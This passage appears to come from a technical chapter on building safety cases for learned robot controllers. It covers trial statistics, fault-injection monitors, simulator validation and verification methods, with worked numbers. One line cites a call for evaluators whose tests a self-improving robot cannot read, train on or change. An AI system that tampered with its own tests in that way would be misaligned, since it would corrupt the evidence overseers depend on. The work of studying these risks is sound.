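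Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, sees confirmation bias behind such failures. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and overlook or explain away the rest. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. Her objection applies to the arm, because the people who wrote the six claims want the test to go ahead. They also chose the defeaters, so they may have picked ones they already knew how to answer.

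Haddon-Cave recommended reforming safety cases rather than abolishing them. He wanted them renamed "risk cases", kept short and easy to understand, and left to people who know the equipment. Defenders of safety cases add that every decision to switch on a robot rests on some argument, and that nobody can criticize an argument the engineers haven't written down. They also point to methods like that of Goodenough and his colleagues, in which confidence grows only as the case's writers find and eliminate reasons for doubt.

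These replies show that a safety case need not be biased, but they do not remove the incentive to bias it. Listing defeaters can become a formality as easily as listing hazards can. Assigning the search for defeaters to a reviewer who gains nothing from the test helps more. The reviewer might spend a day with the restrained arm trying to find a fault that disproves one of the claims, and the team would have to record every attempt.

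Numerical predictions also help, provided the team writes them down before the test. In the safety case for the arm, the team predicts that the hand will travel no more than 5 cm after an image freezes. If the outside cameras measure 8 cm, the prediction is false.

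## How much evidence simulation and trials provide

If the hand stops within 5 cm the first time an image freezes, that is weak evidence for the safety case's prediction, because an arm that overshoots half the time would pass a single test half the time.
Showing a lower failure rate takes more tests, and the number soon exceeds what a team can run on hardware.

### What a run of clean trials shows

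Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the rate at which such a clean run would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n. The table assumes three minutes per hardware trial, including resetting the table.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Time on hardware |
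|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | half an hour |
| 59 | 5% | 3 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 15 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,500 hours |

The WidowX arm succeeded in all ten trials with normal images, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of 26%. If a robot completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1%, and a single failure raises that limit to about 1.6%. The team has to start the count again if it then repairs the robot, because the earlier trials tested a different machine.

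The formula also requires the trials to be independent and to take place under the conditions the claim covers. Three hundred simulated runs with the same starting state and the same random numbers count as one trial. If all the runs take place in daylight, the formula gives no limit on the failure rate in the evening.

Trials cannot establish the reliability that standards require of safety functions. Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing that a safety function meets this limit would take three million hours without such a failure, or more than three years of continuous work by 100 arms. Engineers instead calculate failure rates from data on individual components, which is possible for relays and brakes but not for a VLA model.

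### When a monitor catches every injected fault

The same formula applies to a monitor, with missed faults in place of failed trials. A monitor that misses 5% of faults has a 4.8% chance of catching 59 in a row (0.95⁵⁹), so catching all 59 supports a miss rate below 5%. Supporting a miss rate below 1% requires catching 299 faults in a row.

The 5% limit on the miss rate applies only to faults like the injected ones, in the same proportions. If the 59 faults were 20 black images, 20 frozen images and 19 delayed ones, the limit for each kind separately rises to about 14%. If a tenth of the faults in use are of kinds nobody injected, and the monitor misses all of them, the overall miss rate could be as high as 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%.

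A fault test also provides valid evidence only if the fault took effect. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) injected eight kinds of fault into simulated robot arms and checked each time whether the fault had occurred. Of 74 suitable combinations of task, policy and fault, 63 gave valid evidence. A team that skipped this check might count the other 11 as passes. In 82 valid runs, the robot violated a safety requirement while completing its task, for example by letting go of an object before the other hand was ready. Recording only task success would have missed these violations.

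### Why simulated faults differ from real ones

A simulator can make the check for repeated frames look either worse or better than it is. The check relies on camera noise to make each new frame different, so if the simulator renders images without noise, the check raises a false alarm whenever nothing moves. Simulated freezes are usually exact copies of a frame, which the check always catches, but video compression may hide a real freeze.

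Timing differs between simulation and real robots because many simulators pause while the policy computes its next command, but a real arm keeps moving. For instance, Tian and colleagues' simulated delay lasts four calls to the policy, however long each call takes. On a real robot with an overloaded computer, the same four calls could take twice as long, which would double the position error.

Simulators only approximate contact, and on real hardware contact also affects the sensors. An impact can shake the wrist camera or pull a cable loose, so a real fault may begin when it would do the most harm. Test software that injects faults at random moments will rarely make a fault coincide with an impact.

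Lighting, shadows and surfaces depend on the rendering software, and learned policies can be very sensitive to them. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, trained NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 on one group of LIBERO tasks. The model succeeded in 97.65% of test episodes in LIBERO's own simulator, MuJoCo, but in none of 68 industrial scenarios in another simulator, Isaac Sim. Kim attributes the failure to the change of simulator, but the objects, table and layout changed as well. A scripted controller completed all 68 scenarios, so the tasks were possible, but there could still have been an error in the images sent to GR00T or in the conversion of its outputs into movements. The result is good evidence that a benchmark score may not carry over to a new setting, but it does not isolate the cause.

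### Checking a simulator against the robot

A team can check a simulator with recordings from the real arm:

1. Record runs on hardware with outside cameras, including some with real faults, such as a covered lens, an unplugged cable or a shifted bracket.
2. Start the simulator in the same state and replay the same commands.
3. Compare the paths of the hand and the cup, the delays, and the size and pattern of the sensor errors.
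4. Run the monitor on both sets of readings and compare its detection times and false alarms.
5. Repeat the comparison on recordings that nobody used to adjust the simulator.

Replaying commands tests the simulated physics and sensors but not how the policy reacts to them. Testing those reactions requires the policy to control both the simulated and the real arm from matching starting positions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that program robots, notes that researchers rarely make this comparison. It gives one example in which programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones.

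*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compared robot policies' performance in simulation and in reality from identical starting states, but with too few trials for precise results. The researchers then ran 200 simulated trials per policy from random starting states. These extra trials made the simulated success rates more precise but did not reduce the uncertainty about the real ones.

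A simulator can predict how often a robot completes a task without predicting how often it does something unsafe. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies in four settings on a simulated and a real Franka arm, with 30 runs per policy and setting on each arm. Across the twelve pairs of results, the correlation between simulation and hardware was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for success without a safety violation, but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations.

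With only twelve pairs, the true correlation for violations could lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.6, by a standard approximation. Peng and colleagues also matched the simulated scenes to the real ones only roughly, and a human operator judged violations on hardware while software judged them in simulation. Still, even a correlation of 0.6 would be too low for a safety case. The simulator did reproduce the kind of unsafe behaviour seen on hardware. In both settings, GR00T sometimes knocked an object over before opening a drawer. Simulation therefore seems more useful for finding out what can go wrong than for estimating how often it will.

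### Combining a few hardware trials with many simulated ones

A simulator with a known error can still make hardware trials more informative. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, pair each hardware trial with a simulated copy of the same scene and use the pairs to correct a much larger set of simulated runs. With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure:

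estimate = average simulated score in the large set + average of (real score − simulated score) in the pairs

Suppose the arm succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 60 further scenes, each tested both ways, it succeeds 54 times in simulation and 48 times on hardware. The results differ in only six scenes, where the arm succeeded in simulation but failed on hardware. The correction is −6/60, or −10 percentage points, so the estimated success rate on hardware is 80%.

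The hardware trials alone also give 80%, but with a standard error of 5.2 percentage points. The combined estimate has a standard error of 4.0 points, about the same as 100 hardware trials would give. It is more precise because the simulator predicts most of the individual outcomes, so the differences between simulated and real outcomes vary less than the real outcomes do. If the simulated failures were unrelated to the real ones, the standard error would be 6.5 points, and the team would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator.

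In their own tests, Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials to reach similar precision. They also show a case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help. Their method gives valid error margins for any number of trials if the scenes are independent random draws from the conditions of interest and the hardware outcomes are recorded correctly.

Simulation helps much less with rare harm that it does not reproduce. If a loose cable causes a dangerous movement in 5% of real runs but never in simulation, there is about a 5% chance that the movement will not occur in 59 hardware trials, and adding a million simulated runs would not change that chance.

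### ROBOGATE: searching for the edge of failure

Random tests waste effort on conditions in which a robot nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Kim's ROBOGATE method, from March 2026, searches in two stages for the boundary between these two kinds of conditions. The tests use a scripted pick-and-place controller in Isaac Sim.

The first stage spreads 20,000 simulated runs evenly over the test conditions, half with a Franka Panda arm and half with a UR5e, which has a suction gripper. For the Franka, eight conditions vary, including friction, the object's mass and size, the number of obstacles and the error in the joint positions. The software divides the range of each continuous condition into ten parts and keeps the parts in which the arm succeeded in 30 to 70% of runs. The second stage adds 10,000 runs with the Franka within those narrower ranges. The 30,000 runs took less than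 14 hours on one computer, while the same number of hardware trials would take 1,500 hours.

From the Franka runs, Kim derives a formula for the friction coefficient at which half the attempts succeed, where m is the object's mass in kilograms:

friction = (1.469 + 0.419 m) / (3.691 − 1.400 m)

A 0.1 kg object needs a friction coefficient of 0.43 for half of attempts to succeed. For a 1 kg object, the formula gives 0.82, although the paper states 0.62. Kim suggests using such boundaries as operating limits, but a practical limit would need a wide margin because half of attempts still fail at the boundary.

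Adding the second stage raised the AUROC of a model that predicts failures from 0.754 to 0.780. The second model also had twice as much data, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from choosing the conditions well.

The most relevant result for a robot with few sensors is that success fell to 50% at a joint error of about 0.01 radians, which moves the hand of a 0.85 m arm by almost a centimetre. The 95% range for this threshold is 0.0004 to 0.02 radians, which is too wide to set a calibration limit.

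The method assumes that the chosen conditions are the ones that matter, that they can vary independently, and that the boundary lies in the same place on a real arm. Kim has not yet tested the last assumption but plans to do so with 500 hardware trials. Until then, the map is a good guide to which hardware trials to run first.

### Verifying a policy over a whole region

ROBOGATE maps where a finished controller fails. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, a paper from August, instead keep training a policy until it passes a statistical test. They applied the method to a cart that balances a pole and to a quadrotor:

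1. Start with a small region of positions and speeds in which a simple controller is provably stable, under an approximate model of the robot.
2. Train a neural network to keep within the safety limits from a sample of starting states in this region.
3. Test it in simulation from new random starting states.
4. If it breaks a limit or performs worse than promised, add those cases to the training set and return to step 2.
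5. If it passes, enlarge the region in one direction and repeat.

The policy passes only if tests show with 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a violation or to worse performance than promised. By the formula for clean trials, this takes 459 scenarios in a row with neither outcome. The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the starting region for the cart and 224 times for the quadrotor. The quadrotor's figure is larger because its state has twelve dimensions and the cart's has four. Per dimension, both regions grew by about 57%.

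Four policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning failed the same test. In the enlarged regions, they violated the limits in 7 to 20% of scenarios with the cart and in 15 to 54% with the quadrotor.

The 99% confidence applies to one test, but the procedure may test many policies before one passes. If 50 unsafe policies each had a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. Dividing the permitted error among the tests would solve this, but the tests would have to be longer.

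The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. The final policies also worked on a real cart and quadrotor, even in wind from a strong fan. The same wind made the quadrotor's provably stable controller fail. That controller's proof depended on a model that no longer matched the aircraft. The policies from the first round of training had also passed the statistical test, for the smaller region, but neither could complete the quadrotor's course in a second, more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer. Their results fit that view but also show that passing the test in one simulator does not guarantee success in another.

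The sensor assumptions are optimistic. The real quadrotor's state was measured by a motion-capture system in the flight cage, which few working robots have. The more robust version of each policy was trained with random errors of about 5% of each reading. These errors average out and vanish when the reading is zero, so they do not represent a constant error, such as a camera that is always 3 cm off. The method could include frozen or biased readings among its scenarios, but the guarantee would then depend on how realistic those faults were.

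### Dejavu: evidence from a policy that is already safe

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that avoids relying on the simulator's accuracy. Dejavu trains a new policy in simulation, then uses real data collected by an older, safe policy to decide whether to use the new one. The new policy does not act on the real robot until it has passed this check.

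This works by reweighting the recorded runs. Suppose the old policy moves slowly 80% of the time, with a 0.5% chance of a collision, and fast 20% of the time, with a 2% chance. The new policy would move fast half the time. Each recorded fast run therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each slow run 0.5/0.8 = 0.625:

expected collision rate = 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 2% = 1.25%

This is the rate the new policy would have if it controlled the robot, which it has never done. Dejavu calculates an upper limit on such a rate and accepts the new policy only if the limit is below a chosen maximum. The limit remains valid no matter how often the software checks it, so testing can stop as soon as there is enough data.

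The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- The cost of each step has a known maximum.
- The weight of a run never exceeds a known limit.
- Nobody trained or selected the new policy using the current policy's real data or test results.
- The first policy is safe.
- The recorded runs are independent, and the robot and its surroundings do not change.

The limit on the weights keeps the new policy close to the old one. Weights multiply over a run, so if the new policy is 10% more likely to choose each of 50 recorded actions, the weight reaches about 117. Dejavu provides no information about actions that the old policy never takes. It also needs the probability of each action, which is hard to calculate for models such as π0.5 that generate movements from random numbers.

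Tangri and Calliess allow a 2.5% chance that the first policy is unsafe and 7.5% for all later errors combined. The probability is therefore at least 90% that every policy Dejavu puts into use will keep its average cost within the limit, though single runs can still be harmful. Splitting the 7.5% over an endless series of tests avoids the repeated-testing problem in Curcio and colleagues' method.

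The experiments used three simulated tasks, each with a second simulator in place of the real world, and 20 training runs per task. Dejavu stayed within its guarantee and earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. A method that learned directly in the "real" environment earned the most but often broke the limit. Two of the tasks allowed up to 10 million steps of "real" data. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second would need almost six days of continuous operation to collect that much. Tangri and Calliess say the main limitation is the need for data.

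### When the record of success is wrong

Every method above requires a record of how each run ended. On a robot with few sensors, that record may come from the same sensor that misleads the policy.

| Method | Source of the outcome | What survives a faulty sensor | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean trials | the robot's log or an observer | independence of the trials | the count of failures |
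| Paired trials | hardware log and simulator | random choice of scenes | the correction |
| ROBOGATE | simulator | the map of simulated failures | its match to the faulty robot |
| Statistical verification | simulator | the guarantee in simulation | its match to the faulty robot |
| Dejavu | costs logged on the robot | the limit on costs, usually the weights | the cost estimate, and perhaps the safe start |

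In the example with 60 pairs, suppose the sensor records a false success in the six scenes where the simulated and real arms disagreed. With this faulty log, the simulator seems to predict every outcome, so the correction falls to zero, the estimate rises from 80% to 90%, and the calculated margin of error shrinks.

Dejavu can also fail without any visible sign. If a camera does not register collisions, the recorded costs are zero, which is a permitted value, so an unsafe policy can pass. The first policy may have been judged safe using costs from the same camera, in which case its safety was never established either. A fault that starts partway through data collection also violates the assumption that nothing changes.

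When a recorder misses a known share of failures at random, a team can correct for it:

highest true failure rate = highest recorded failure rate / (1 − share missed)

If the recorder misses half the failures, 300 trials with no recorded failures support an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate, instead of 1%. If it misses every failure of one kind, the trials provide no upper limit on the rate of that kind.

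To find out what the recorder misses, the team needs a separate source, such as outside cameras or a person who inspects the table. Checking a random sample takes less work but supports only a weaker claim. If a person checks 59 of the 300 recorded successes and finds them all genuine, up to 5% of the 300 could still be false. Lowering that limit to 1% requires checking all 300.

In *HazardArena* (2026), a person classified the outcomes of the hardware trials using the arm's wrist and scene cameras. This avoids errors in an automatic success detector, but the person cannot see anything the cameras miss. For robots that improve themselves, *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls for an evaluator outside the system, with tests that the robot's improvement procedure cannot read, train on or change. The evaluator would still need its own sensors.

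### Can simulation show that hardware is safe?

Researchers disagree about how much a safety case can rely on simulation, but there are strong reasons not to rely on it alone. Simulation cannot reveal a fault that nobody has put into the simulator. In ManiGuard, violation rates in simulation barely correlated with those on hardware, and policies that passed Curcio and colleagues' test failed in another simulator. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, notes that guarantees from virtual tests often fail once a robot leaves the lab.

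Tests meant to establish safety could also hurt someone. Sinha and colleagues call real-world safety testing "unsafe by definition" and conclude that a safety case must rely on offline evaluation, which for them includes statistically rigorous hardware trials as well as simulation. Their argument is strongest for rare and severe harm, such as a humanoid falling on a child, which nobody should risk in 300 test runs.

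These positions do not conflict, because some informative hardware tests are safe. The team testing the cup-grasping arm can first confirm by measurement that its force, speed and reach stay within harmless limits, which requires neither a simulator nor a trustworthy policy. The team can also use harmless props. *HazardArena* ran 100 trials per condition on a real arm, in scenes that represented hazards such as fire but contained no physical danger.

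Evidence that should satisfy both sides could come from this sequence:

1. Measure the physical limits on the real arm with nobody in reach.
2. Simulate each kind of fault at thousands of random moments, and write down the predicted detection times and hand movements.
3. Draw at least 59 of those scenarios at random for each kind of fault, and repeat them on the limited arm with harmless objects and outside cameras.
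4. If the predictions hold, use the simulator to choose further tests and to fill in conditions between those tested. Otherwise, correct it and draw new scenarios.
5. Before raising the speed or force, repeat the sequence for the new limits.

If the third step produces no misses, the team can claim a miss rate below 5% for each kind of fault on this arm. Testing five kinds of fault would take 295 hardware trials, or about 15 hours. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, recommend stating what each piece of evidence supports and what it leaves unproved. Here the hardware trials would support the claimed miss rate, while the simulated runs would support only the choice of scenarios.

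Tests on a slow arm may not reveal vibrations or delays that matter at full speed, so each increase in speed carries some risk that no earlier test has measured. Some dangers also cannot be reproduced safely with all the relevant physics. A team can drop a humanoid onto a crash-test dummy and test its cameras in artificial fog, but it cannot safely test a humanoid falling in a crowded, foggy street. For such combinations, simulation may be the only evidence available before deployment, and the safety case should then restrict the robot to conditions in which the team has checked the simulator against hardware tests.
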